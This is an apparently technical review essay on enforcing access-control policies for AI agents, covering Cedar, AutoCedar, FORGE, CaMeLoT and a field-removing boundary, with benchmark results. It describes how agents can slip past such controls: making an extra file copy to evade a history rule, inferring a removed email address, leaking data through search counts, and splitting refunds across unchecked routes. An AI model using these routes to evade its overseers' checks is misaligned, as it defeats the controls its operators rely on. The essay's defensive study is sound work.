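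The live comparison at the decision point also leaves out argument changes, though Shaw's test suite compares them. A policy can require a boundary to remove an access key from a call before forwarding it. If a fault in the Python engine leaves the key in place, both engines can still return "allow", and the boundary forwards the call with the key.

Shaw counts disagreement as failing closed, because the decision point returns no decision. But whether the action is blocked depends on the boundary. A role with Oathpost's default setting lets calls proceed when no usable decision is available, presumably including when the engines disagree. The second engine would then detect the fault and raise an alert, but the action would still go ahead.

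### Time per decision

Shaw timed 77 cases that all four boundaries could handle, in five runs on one laptop:

| Boundary | Median (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's code | 39.5 | 68.1 |
| Coding-agent hook | 43.9 | 72.5 |
| Network proxy | 54.7 | 90.8 |
| MCP gateway | 91.8 | 139.9 |

Each figure includes the time to run both policy engines and write the decision to a database. The policy rules probably account for little of it. Ali and colleagues' simpler rules took less than a microsecond inside a single program, with no network or database. At Shaw's gateway, denied calls took nearly as long as allowed ones, although the gateway forwards only the latter, so most of the extra time comes from the gateway's own handling of the message.

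If a refund passed through the wrapper, the gateway and the proxy in turn, and the delays added up, the three checks would take about 186 milliseconds. A tuned system on separate machines could be faster or slower. The hook's figure excludes the time a coding agent takes to start the hook.

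## Experiments on turning written requirements into policies

If a policy gives the wrong people access, every boundary that enforces it will let them in. As with the mistyped refund limit, Cedar's analyser can find this mistake only if someone has also stated formally what the policy should allow. Suppose a company handbook says that only managers may approve large refunds, but gives no amount. The analyser cannot determine whether "large" means over 500 dollars or over 5,000, so someone has to choose a number. The analyser then checks the policy against that number, even if it is the wrong one.

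Rules precise enough to check are uncommon, at least in research on agents. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 49 gave the agent no rules, 19 gave only general goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", and seven gave checkable rules. They also tried to infer the rules behind other benchmarks from the test cases, but the cases often contradicted each other. To pass one benchmark, an agent must refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified in one task, but answer a nearly identical question in another.

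Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, describe a dilemma. A language model adds nothing when the requirements are complete and unambiguous, because ordinary software can compile them into a policy. But if the requirements are ambiguous, there is no standard for checking the model's policy. *AutoCedar* tries to avoid this by having a model find the ambiguities first and a reviewer settle them one at a time.

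### From six sentences to a formal target

In the paper's example, a musician shares a new album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track after its release. The app should deny every other request.

The model first proposes the schema in small pieces, each declaring one action, attribute or type. A reviewer approves or rejects each piece. In the example, the model proposed attributes linking a track to its album, the album to a band, and the band to its members.

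Next the model maps each sentence to the requests it affects. The sentence about the producer includes the words "may also download any track". The word "also" could add a second way to qualify, so that a producer outside the band may download. It could in principle narrow the first way instead, so that a user would have to be both the producer and in the band. The map records the first reading, and the reviewer can object to it.

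The model then writes a short Cedar condition for each sentence that states a requirement:

| Requirement | Place in the map | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Band members may download | One way to download | `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)` |
| The producer may also download | A second way to download | `principal.isProducer` |
| No downloads under embargo | Limit on all downloads | `!resource.underEmbargo` |
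| Fans may stream after release | One way to stream | `principal.isFan && resource.isReleased` |

Before the reviewer sees a condition, Cedar's tools check that it fits the schema, matches some requests but not all, and never raises an error. The reviewer then reads the condition in plain English beside the original sentence.

From the approved pieces, ordinary code calculates the target, which consists of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow. A ceiling limits what the policy may allow. Let *b* mean that the user belongs to the album's band, *p* that the user is a producer, and *e* that the track is under embargo. The target for downloads is:

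- **First floor:** *b* and not *e*
- **Second floor:** *p* and not *e*
- **Ceiling:** (*b* or *p*) and not *e*

In general, let *L* be all the requests in the floors, *U* the requests that every ceiling permits, and *P* the requests that the policy allows. The policy meets the target if

*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*.

For downloads, *L* and *U* are the same set because, under the musician's document, the app denies everything else. The target therefore fixes exactly which downloads a policy must allow. Without that rule, the system would ask the reviewer whether the list of people who may download is complete. If the reviewer answered no, the ceiling *U* would widen to "not *e*", and a policy that let every user download any track not under embargo would meet the target.

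### The band member who belongs to another band

A simpler schema could have stored each user's role as text. The first condition would then be `principal.role == "band member"`, which looks right and passes every check but lets a member of any band download this album.

No later check can detect the error, because the floors, the ceiling and the policy would all use the same role, and the data would not record which band a user belongs to. The solver therefore can't produce a counterexample that distinguishes a drummer in this band from a drummer in another. The reviewer has to notice the problem while approving the schema.

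The model avoided this mistake for the band but may have made it for the producer. The approved condition `principal.isProducer` is true for anyone the app lists as a producer, whichever album they worked on. *AutoCedar* uses this condition to demonstrate corrections. If a reviewer decides that the sentence means only this album's producer, the system adds a `producer` attribute to albums and rewrites that one condition, leaving the other approvals in place. This correction happens only if a reviewer objects, and in this run the reviewer was a language model that had approved the condition.

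The target also covers only actions that the document mentions. A rule in the final policy that let fans delete tracks would not violate any floor or ceiling, because none of the six sentences is about deletion.

### Repair from counterexamples

Once the target is fixed, the model writes the policy, and Cedar's tools compare it with each floor and ceiling. In the album example, the first attempt passed. To show a failure, the researchers deleted the rule that forbids downloads under embargo, so that the policy allowed a download whenever *b* or *p* was true. The solver then looked for a download that the policy allows and the ceiling doesn't:

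(*b* or *p*) and not ((*b* or *p*) and not *e*).

This simplifies to (*b* or *p*) and *e*. The solver's counterexample was a producer who wasn't in the band downloading a track under embargo. The system passes such a request back to the model with the failed check and an instruction to tighten the policy, or to loosen it if the policy falls short of a floor. By default, the model can try up to 20 times, and it can't change the target.

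Each floor is already a Cedar `permit` rule, and *AutoCedar* acknowledges that joining the floors gives a policy that meets any target the system calculates. The model's search is needed only for targets from elsewhere, which can include looser demands, such as requiring at least one request of some kind to succeed. So the first half of the dilemma still holds. Once the reviewer has approved the conditions, ordinary software could write a correct policy, and most of the difficulty lies in getting the conditions right.

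### What the 221 and the 178 measure

The paper reports three main tests:

| Test | What the system received | Measure of success | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CedarBench | Requirements, schema and target | Policy meets the given target | 221 of 221 | Not comparable |
| Reference cases | Requirements and schema | Policy allows exactly what the reference policy allows | 178 of 200 | 132 of 200 |
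| Three requirement documents | Requirements only | Correct decision on a request the schema can express | 268 of 270 | 109 of 253 |

In direct generation, a model writes the policy in one go, without a reviewed target. In the second and third tests, both methods used GPT-6-Luna.

CedarBench is the paper's own benchmark. Of its 221 tasks, 79 are variations on official Cedar examples, and the researchers wrote the other 142 by hand. Each task comes with its own target, so the perfect score shows that a model can find a policy that passes a known set of checks when told which ones it failed. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 met the target in 85 when given only the requirements and schema, in 94 with the verifier's ordinary error messages, and in all 100 with the instructions to tighten or loosen the policy.

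In the second test, the system had to build the target itself, and its result was compared with a separate reference policy. The system finished 197 of the 200 cases. All 197 policies met their own targets, but 19 differed from the reference policy, each because of an error in the target. In 17 of the 19, a floor included requests that the reference policy denies, so the check forced the policy to grant too much access.

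The third test used requirements for a course registration system, a conference manager and iTrust, a medical records application. The researchers turned existing annotations of these documents into 316 requests with expected decisions. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of them, and the directly generated schemas could express 253. If the requests a schema couldn't express are counted as failures, AutoCedar got about 85 per cent right and direct generation about 34 per cent.

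Most of this gap comes from iTrust, where direct generation decided 51 of 189 expressible requests correctly, compared with 58 of 64 on the other two documents. Its iTrust schema used broad actions and a generic resource type, which made more requests expressible but left out distinctions that the rules depend on. This resembles the failure with the band member's role, on a larger scale.

A person can do the reviewing, but *AutoCedar* has not yet tested its system with human reviewers. The 178 correct policies therefore don't show how many errors people would catch or add. The requirements in the reference cases were also easier than usual, because a model wrote them from structured specifications and they were more explicit than real documents.

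### An exception that lifts the wrong restriction

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested how well recent models write Cedar from requirements in a single attempt. On 375 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra produced valid Cedar 98 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 every time. But only 34 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 31 per cent of Claude Opus 5's met the full target. On average, the policies still passed over 70 per cent of the checks for a scenario.

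One of their examples shows how a policy can be nearly right. A company lets its finance managers make payments only in business hours, and only on approved invoices unless they are using the corporate network. Let *h* mean business hours, *a* an approved invoice and *n* the corporate network. For a finance manager, the intended condition is

*h* and (*a* or *n*).

A natural way to write the exception is as a separate rule for the corporate network, which gives

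(*h* and *a*) or *n*.

The second version lets a manager on the corporate network issue payments at midnight. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a mistake, which it is when judged against the target they chose. The second version is correct, however, if "unless" applies to both restrictions, which is also a reasonable reading. Only the person who wrote the sentence can say which was intended. Zhou and colleagues warn that models trained on their data may partly learn the interpretations of ambiguous requirements built into it.

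The low scores are harder to interpret because AutoCedar generated the targets, and people and models reviewed only a sample of them. GPT-6-Luna reached 66 per cent in direct generation on the 200 reference cases, even though it had to match the reference policy exactly. The cases and prompts differ, but some of the failures in the newer study may be reasonable policies that were judged against questionable targets.

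The study gives clearer evidence about feedback. A small model that Zhou and colleagues had trained on verified policies met 43 per cent of the targets. Letting it try again after telling it only that it had failed added two percentage points, while showing it the failed checks and counterexamples raised the figure to 64 per cent. After further training on about a thousand cases from one imaginary organization, the model solved 243 of 256 new cases from that organization, up from 20. It had presumably learned the organization's conventions, which the written requirements alone did not make clear.

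An earlier experiment avoided the ambiguity of other people's requirements by having models write their own. In October 2025, Vatsa and colleagues asked models to explain 587 AWS access policies in English. In a fresh conversation, each model then tried to rebuild the policy from its own explanation. The best model without step-by-step reasoning produced an equivalent policy 45.8 per cent of the time, and the best reasoning model 93.7 per cent. One reasoning model did so only 36 per cent of the time, although its explanations were consistent with one another. Newer models might do better, but these results are a reason not to approve a policy just because a model explains it well.

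### Reading intent out of an application

If nobody has written the requirements down, a model can try to infer them from the application. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 228 public software projects, 53 of which use Cedar. One set of models wrote a policy from each project's code, comments and documentation, without seeing the developers' policy. Other models derived test requests and expected decisions from the same material.

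One of the projects is a bookstore. Its documentation says that publishers can view their own books but doesn't define "own". The code defines it by setting each book's owner to the publisher's username. A comment elsewhere adds that a publisher called Dante may see a particular book owned by William.

The Cedar policies agreed with 82 to 86.5 per cent of the expected decisions, depending on the models. People reviewed a sample of 390 test requests across the study's three policy languages and confirmed 91.5 to 96.9 per cent of them. Faulty tests are probably too rare to explain all the disagreement, so some of the policies must be wrong.

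Agreement between the policy and its tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the same code and comments. If someone added Dante's exception for a demonstration and forgot to remove it, both sets of models would work from the same comment, and the policy would pass its test. Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that both sets may make the same errors. A policy review is often meant to find out whether developers should have built what they did, but code and comments record only what they built.

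### Eighty-eight rules for a medical agent

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested generated policies on an agent's recorded behaviour. They used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patients' records and enters observations, medication orders and referrals. The benchmark has no safety rules, so Hong and colleagues had earlier created 88 for it, without the involvement of any hospital. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of them, and the other 38 came from an automated analysis of possible hazards.

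Hong and colleagues judged 57 of the rules to be within the agent's control and 34 of those to be enforceable by ordinary program code. They implemented 23 by hand. Mondl and colleagues wanted to cover more of the 88 automatically. In their system, one model writes Cedar rules and two critics send them back for correction. The first critic is a set of Cedar tools that check for invalid syntax, rules that don't fit the schema, and contradictions. The second is a language model that judges whether a rule matches the written text. AWS's tool for writing rules in English also relies on general checks like those of the first critic, and neither system has a separate target for each requirement.

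A written rule often lacks a detail that a Cedar policy needs. One of the 88 rules requires retrieving only what is necessary. In Cedar it became a ban on requests for more than 50 results, a number that isn't in the written policy. Cedar can prove that no such request gets through, but the proof doesn't show whether a clinician would agree with the number.

Other rules depend on code that interprets the conversation. The policy permits an urgent order only if the user asked for urgency, and the code tests this by searching for words such as "hurry" and "rush". If it works as described, it may mistake "there's no rush" for a request for urgency. According to a comment in the policy, an earlier version blocked urgent orders even when the user had requested them, which contradicted the written rule.

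### Almost every write blocked

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs, or trajectories, through the policy. Each trajectory is the sequence of an agent's actions on one task. Some tasks were ordinary, and others were adversarial, with a user trying to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. The agent used general web requests in a third of the runs and a specific tool for each function in another third. In the rest, it also had to obey the 23 handwritten rules.

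| Tasks | Agent's tools | All trajectories blocked | Trajectories with a write blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Specific tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Tools and handwritten rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Specific tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Tools and handwritten rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

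The policy blocked all 99 adversarial trajectories that contained a write, meaning an attempt to add something to a patient's record, but it also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary tasks that contained one. A single rule forbidding every write would have blocked all 358, so the results don't show that the policy can tell a harmful entry from a legitimate one.

The most likely reason is a rule that forbids any write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it. The rule is sensible, but the recorded agents were working without it and seldom met its condition in a form the software recognized. A live agent might have responded to a refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again, but a replayed recording can't show this.

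Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rates as a sign that their policy covers more of the 88 rules than the handwritten version does. They say they measured coverage and didn't test whether the agent remained useful. But a block rate measures coverage only indirectly, since one very broad rule can raise it as much as dozens of precise ones.

With specific tools, the policy blocked 173 ordinary trajectories, of which only 79 contained a write. The other 94 only read records, which contradicts their claim that a trajectory without a write can't be blocked.

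Hong and colleagues measured how often the agent completed its task, which allows a rough estimate of how many successful runs the Cedar policy would have blocked. With the handwritten rules in place, the agent completed 67 per cent of the 300 ordinary tasks, or about 200. If the replay used those same runs, the Cedar policy blocked 167 of them. Only about 100 runs had failed, so at least 67 of the blocked runs must have completed their tasks. Some of these may have broken one of the 88 rules along the way, so the blocks were not necessarily mistakes, and nobody has checked which ones were.

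### What a test of over-blocking would need

A test would first need writes that somebody has labelled as permitted, preferably a clinician who hasn't seen the generated policy. Pairs of cases that differ in one respect would be especially useful:

| Attempted medication order | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| The user has confirmed the patient and the order | Allow |
| The same order without confirmation | Deny |
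| A confirmed urgent order that the user asked to be urgent | Allow |
| A confirmed order that the agent made urgent on its own | Deny |

A policy that forbids every write gets two of these four right, so it no longer looks perfect. Reporting refusals separately for permitted and forbidden orders would show whether a new policy does better.

The agent would also have to run live, with a real or simulated user who can answer its questions. Otherwise the test can't distinguish a refusal that adds one message from one that ends the task. Hong and colleagues ran such a comparison for their handwritten rules. The agent completed 59 per cent of the ordinary tasks with specific tools alone and 67 per cent with the rules added. With general web requests it completed 64 per cent, too close to 67 to establish a difference. They suggest that refusals helped because the error message explained what was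 wrong and the agent could try something else.

Strict rules therefore don't have to make an agent less useful. But this result covers 23 rules that people wrote and tested against the benchmark, and it doesn't show that the same holds for a larger set generated by a model. One benchmark run cost about 80 dollars, so cost is unlikely to prevent a similar test of the Cedar policy.

A floor, which states what the policy must allow, could reveal some over-blocking before any run. If the policy's owner specified that a confirmed, correctly completed medication order must be allowed, Cedar's "implies" check would find any rule that blocks one. The check would have found the rule that blocked urgent orders even at the user's request. It wouldn't show whether the software ever recognizes a confirmation, because the solver treats that as an unknown.

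### Whether people can judge what they approve

Floors, ceilings and small conditions all rely on a reviewer, so their value depends on how well people judge formal rules. There is little evidence on this, and it is not very encouraging.

Vatsa and colleagues gave 41 software engineers and graduate students two tasks with AWS policies. In the first, a policy contained several narrow rules and one broad rule that gave access to every storage folder. In the second, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. They worked first from the policy text and then with a summary of what the policy allows. Software had calculated the summary, and a language model had shortened it.

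| Question | Correct from the text | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy open? | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name one folder it opens by mistake | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| What did the edit add? | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| What did the edit remove? | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

The correct answer to the last two questions was "nothing", and most participants who worked from the text got them wrong. Everyone used the summary second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers estimate that practice could explain roughly half of the gain on the three questions that improved most. A summary like this would probably help a reviewer notice that a policy permits too much, but the study didn't ask participants to judge whether a policy matched written requirements.

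Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) came closer to that question in *STL*, though they didn't test access policies. They asked 62 people whether formal rules for a robot team guaranteed that it would win a game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy them, or that the team could follow them and still lose. They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing.

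People tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Those who knew formal methods scored better but tended to be overconfident, and participants as a whole were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the formulas into English made no clear difference. That is a problem for systems like AutoCedar that show reviewers plain English, although AutoCedar's conditions are much shorter than the rules in the game.

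*AutoCedar* includes a small study in which 14 people compared excerpts from two policies and chose the one that handled a given request better. They preferred the system's policy to the directly generated one in 82 of 98 answers. This shows that readers can recognize the better of two policies when given a specific request, but a reviewer usually sees only one policy and has to think of the troublesome request themselves.

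Counterexamples might help here, since a request by a drummer from another band is easier to judge than a formula, but none of these studies tested them. An experiment could give reviewers schema pieces and conditions with a few planted errors, such as one in the band member's role. It could also show half of the reviewers some sample requests, then count how many errors each group approves.

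## Behaviour that single-request rules cannot describe

Some requirements concern several requests together, so a company can lose money even when a reviewer has correctly approved every rule. Suppose the company wants total refunds on any order to stay under 500 dollars. If the agent refunds 300 dollars in the morning and another 300 dollars on the same order in the afternoon, a rule that caps each refund separately allows both, for a total of 600 dollars.

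A single request can also hide where information came from and what an allowed call really does:

| What the company wants | What one request shows | What a check would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order stay under 500 dollars in total | The amount of this refund | Earlier refunds |
| A customer's email can't cause payment records to leave the company | The message and its recipient | What influenced the message |
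| A refund changes nothing except the order's balance | The tool's name and arguments | What the tool does when it runs |

### A running total in the request

Since Cedar stores nothing between requests, the usual answer is that the application keeps the total and passes it in as context:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.refunded_so_far + context.refund_amount < 500 };
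```

The morning refund gives 0 + 300, which passes, and the afternoon refund gives 300 + 300, which doesn't. Cedar's analyser can prove that every allowed request satisfies *t* + *a* < 500, where *t* is the total that the application supplies and *a* is the new amount. But *t* is one of the solver's unknowns, so the proof would still be valid if the application always sent 0. Whether customers receive less than 500 dollars depends on the program that keeps the total.

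Every boundary also has to use the same total. If the agent's wrapper and the gateway keep separate totals, the agent can refund 300 dollars through a route that only the wrapper checks and 300 more through a route that only the gateway checks. If they share a total but both add each refund to it, one refund of 300 dollars counts as 600, and the company refuses the customer's next legitimate refund.

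Whether a spending cap holds can also depend on timing. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which an agent with a total cap of 5,000 dollars requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. Wei and Xiong prove that a shared limit holds if the system reserves the money in one indivisible step before each payment. Zhou and Zhang report a similar condition for Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets. Its guarantee assumes that it admits actions one at a time.

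Other kinds of state can enter Cedar in the same way. In *OpenKedge* (2026), a Cedar rule forbids an agent with a trust score below 0.8 from changing anything that a person edited in the past hour. Other software calculates the score, and proofs about the rule do not cover that calculation.

### Rules that read the agent's history

Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, moves this bookkeeping into the policy engine. Its rules can count earlier events, add up their amounts or require a certain order. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if someone approved the same sale in the past hour. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the condition on the event history and passes the result to Cedar as context. Dogwood therefore automates the workaround but does not change what Cedar itself can evaluate.

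AWS's service keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. The afternoon refund would pass under a new identifier because the count would start again, a limit AWS acknowledges. A condition can look back 24 hours at most, so it can't include a refund from last week. Adding or changing a temporal rule ends the open sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history. A company that wants a lifetime limit per order still needs its own ledger.

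Cedar's formal analysis doesn't cover rules that use Dogwood's temporal conditions, but some rules about past actions can still be analysed. To enforce "no outside messages after reading a payment record", a monitor only has to record whether the agent has read one. *Agentproof* (2026) compiles rules of this kind into finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, so a computer can examine every state. *Tether*'s verifier also handles rules that depend on earlier actions.

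*LEANGUARD* (2026) supports rules requiring that something happened within a time window or has held since some event. It proves in Lean that the program evaluating these rules agrees with their logical definition on every history. The proof covers only the evaluator, so an author can still write a rule that permits too much.

Rules about history are also an awkward way to track data. In a comparison in *Tether*, an agent copies a confidential file before uploading it. Dogwood has no recursion, so the rule's author has to write out each copying step, and an agent can evade the rule by making one more copy than it covers. If the agent works through a general command line, a rule can't extract the new file's name from the command. The comparison comes from a competing project, but the missing recursion is a real difference between the languages.

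### Following information with Datalog

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE that does use recursion. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Before each action, it evaluates rules written in Datalog, the logic language from which Rego descends. A rule set for the support agent could look like this:

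```
outside(E) :- customer_email(E).
outside(E) :- depends_on(E, D), outside(D).
private(E) :- payment_record(E).
private(E) :- depends_on(E, D), private(D).
deny(A)    :- external_message(A), outside(A), private(A).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Suppose the agent reads a customer's email (event 1) and a payment record (event 2), writes a summary of both (event 3), and tries to send the summary outside the company (event 4). The second rule marks event 3 as `outside` because it depends on event 1, and then marks event 4 because it depends on event 3. The fourth rule spreads the `private` mark from event 2 in the same way. Event 4 then has both marks, so FORGE blocks it. A longer chain of summaries would lead to the same result.

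In principle, Cedar could make this decision with its entity hierarchy. The application would store each event as an entity whose parents are the events it depends on, and a rule could use `in` to test for a marked ancestor. As with the running total, the application would have to build the graph correctly.

FORGE always reaches a decision, because Datalog evaluation finishes on any finite set of facts. Analysing the rules in advance is harder, and FORGE's developers acknowledge that checks for contradictions and redundant rules are not always complete when rules are recursive. Cedar's analyser doesn't have this limitation. FORGE's guarantee also assumes that every relevant action reaches the monitor and that the graph includes every relevant influence.

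Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. With a defence that repeats the user's request to the model, 14.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. A stricter information-flow policy stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 33.2 per cent of the tasks.

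On a customer-service benchmark that includes refunds, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. The rules there enforced the business's own procedures, so blocking a wrong action could help the agent complete the task correctly.

Much of the lost work on AgentDojo probably comes from how FORGE decides what influenced a model. It treats each message from a model as dependent on everything in the history the model received. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this kind of labelling as sound but possibly too conservative. One customer email early in a conversation can mark every later message, even unrelated ones.

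Looser tracking can miss real influence. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that ordinary methods follow copied text but lose information that a model rewords or uses to make a choice. In 400 test scenarios, their system found more of these flows than an existing one did. Because it works offline, it can detect leaks but can't prevent them.

An action can also reveal information that its text doesn't contain. If an agent writes to a customer only when a private file contains a fraud warning, even a message that says only "please call us" reveals the warning. *SPA* (2026) deals with this by giving every action inside an "if" the same restrictions as the data in its condition.

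### Checking a plan before it runs

A monitor can refuse a forbidden action, but it can't make an agent perform a required one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent handling a security incident must eventually resolve or escalate the ticket. An agent that never does either breaks the rule, but the monitor has no forbidden action to refuse.

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which one model writes the whole plan as a short program without reading untrusted text. Another model, which has no tools, reads such text and extracts what the plan needs. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states and checks it against rules in temporal logic before any tool runs. One of its rules is

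**AG**(send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "at every step of every possible path". If a plan takes the account number for a refund from a customer's message, the recipient is tainted and the check fails. The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planning model can try again.

The check always finishes because the number of states is finite, but the translation loses detail. CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan. CaMeL still has to enforce rules about concrete values while the plan runs. If the refund amounts are known only then, checking them against the 500-dollar total still requires a running sum.

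*AgentFlow* (2026) starts even earlier, with the agent's source code. It builds a graph of how the agent's parts depend on each other and reports risky paths from prompts to tools. Its evaluation used real agent programs, and two of the researchers inspected the code for false and missed reports. The analysis can uncover a dangerous design before deployment, but source code doesn't contain the messages an agent will later receive.

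| System | What it can state | What a computer can always decide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | Order, counts and sums within a session | Each request | AWS's documentation and examples |
| FORGE | Influence over any number of steps, missing approvals | Each action, but not every comparison of recursive rules | Several benchmarks |
| CaMeLoT | Order, origin of data and required later steps | Whether the finite model of a plan obeys a rule | Tests on AgentDojo policies and security workflows |
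| AgentFlow | Paths from prompts to tools | No general guarantee reported | Inspected reports on real programs |

### An owner's limit that agent rules can only narrow

A system doesn't need to track the influence of data that never reaches the model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at Redpanda, 2026) describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, a method in which the boundary can remove data from a tool's response as well as block the call.

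The data owner sets the maximum that any agent may receive, and rules for a particular agent can only reduce it. Suppose the owner permits names, cities and order histories for up to 500 customers per query, and the support agent's rule allows names, order histories and email addresses for up to 100. The agent gets names and order histories for at most 100 customers, but no email addresses, because the owner didn't permit them.

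If *F* and *G* are the fields that the owner's and the agent's rules keep, the combined result is

fields: *F* ∩ *G* ⊆ *F*; limit: min(500, 100) ≤ 500.

Millstone and colleagues prove that the policy's result doesn't depend on the order in which rules match, that an added restriction never widens access, and that an agent's rules never exceed the owner's maximum. They assume that every call crosses the boundary and that the software describing each tool's data is correct. They don't prove that searching for patterns such as passwords finds every secret in free text.

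Cedar makes the allow-or-deny decision, while annotations on its rules specify which fields to remove. Cedar's analyser ignores these annotations, so it could report two policies as equivalent even if only one of them removes email addresses.

The proofs also hold only if the boundary combines database filters correctly. If the agent asks for "gold or platinum" customers and the policy adds "and in my region", a careless combination applies the region limit only to the platinum customers. This kind of assumption can easily fail. The benchmark's simulated database mishandled combined filters in 116 of the main trials, and in 65 of those it returned a broader selection than it should have. Excluding all 116 trials barely changed the overall result.

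### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark has 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira, which tracks work items, and ServiceNow, which manages IT requests. The researchers ran 3,621 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies. The main comparison gave agents the same six written rules about handling data, with and without the boundary:

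| Share of trials | No rules or boundary | Written rules only | Rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did what the task asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did allowed work without a leak | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

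The written rules made the agents disclose less in their answers, but protected data still reached the model in about half the trials. The boundary prevented this and reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) when every family of similar tasks counted equally. The reduction for individual models ranged from 32.4 to 49.3 points.

A language model judged the last two rows. Completion fell partly because some tasks included forbidden requests. Under the specifications, the boundary should deny ten tasks, hold two for approval, and let only five through unchanged. Five tasks are too few to show how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work, and the medical-agent experiments did not establish this either.

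### Removing a value and preventing its discovery

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full boundary, an agent's answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agent had worked out the address from the person's name and the organization's address format. Some of these answers included the address while explaining why the agent wouldn't disclose it.

In another trial, the agent searched the hidden email field and reported how many records matched. Searching for "@partner" gave two matches, and "yara" and "singh" gave one each. The boundary had removed the addresses from the responses, but the database still used them to select records. The benchmark's automatic measure recorded no failure, because no complete address appeared.

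Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ only in the hidden addresses, and let *V*(*D*) be everything the agent receives from *D*. Removing the field guarantees that the boundary doesn't pass on its contents directly. A stronger property, called noninterference, requires that

*V*(*D*) = *V*(*D*′).

The searches violate noninterference because changing Yara's address could change a count from one to zero. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups, or limiting how much an agent can learn over many queries. They tested none of these, and the last would require a record of earlier queries, which a single-request rule doesn't have.

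Noninterference alone wouldn't prevent the four guesses. If the visible name and the naming convention stay the same, the agent receives the same information whatever the hidden address is. It therefore makes the same guess, which is right whenever the address follows the convention. To prevent this, the owner would have to hide the name or the convention too. A proof that an agent can't learn a value also needs an assumption about what the agent already knows.

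### Permissions and effects

Even with a complete history and correctly labelled data, a policy can permit a call without specifying its effects. A refund tool might also cancel the order or email the customer, although neither action appears in its name or arguments. Wei and Xiong propose granting an agent a set of permitted effects for each task, such as the data it may disclose and the money it may spend.

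To enforce such a grant, the boundary needs an accurate description of each tool's effects. Wei and Xiong call this description an effect contract, an idea they credit to Zhou and Zhang, and their proof that checks on effects are sound assumes that the contracts are true. Existing tools often lack much simpler descriptions. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to describe that structure before a boundary can reliably remove a field.

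The two surveys, both from November 2026, agree that authorizing single calls is too narrow and that the agent's choice of plan affects how much authority it needs, but they disagree about what to do next. Zhou and Zhang divide existing work into policies, identity, checks on actions and information-flow control, and treat these as complementary parts that designers can combine. They place FORGE among the checks on actions, although its main example concerns information flow.

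Wei and Xiong compared 55 systems with their own model, which includes grants, plans, delegation, data flow and state, and found that none covers all five. They conclude that the field needs a shared formal definition of authority before it adds more safeguards. Such a definition would make it easier to state what a combination of Cedar, FORGE and a boundary that removes fields has to preserve. However, FORGE and Redpanda's boundary have already reduced failures in tests without one.
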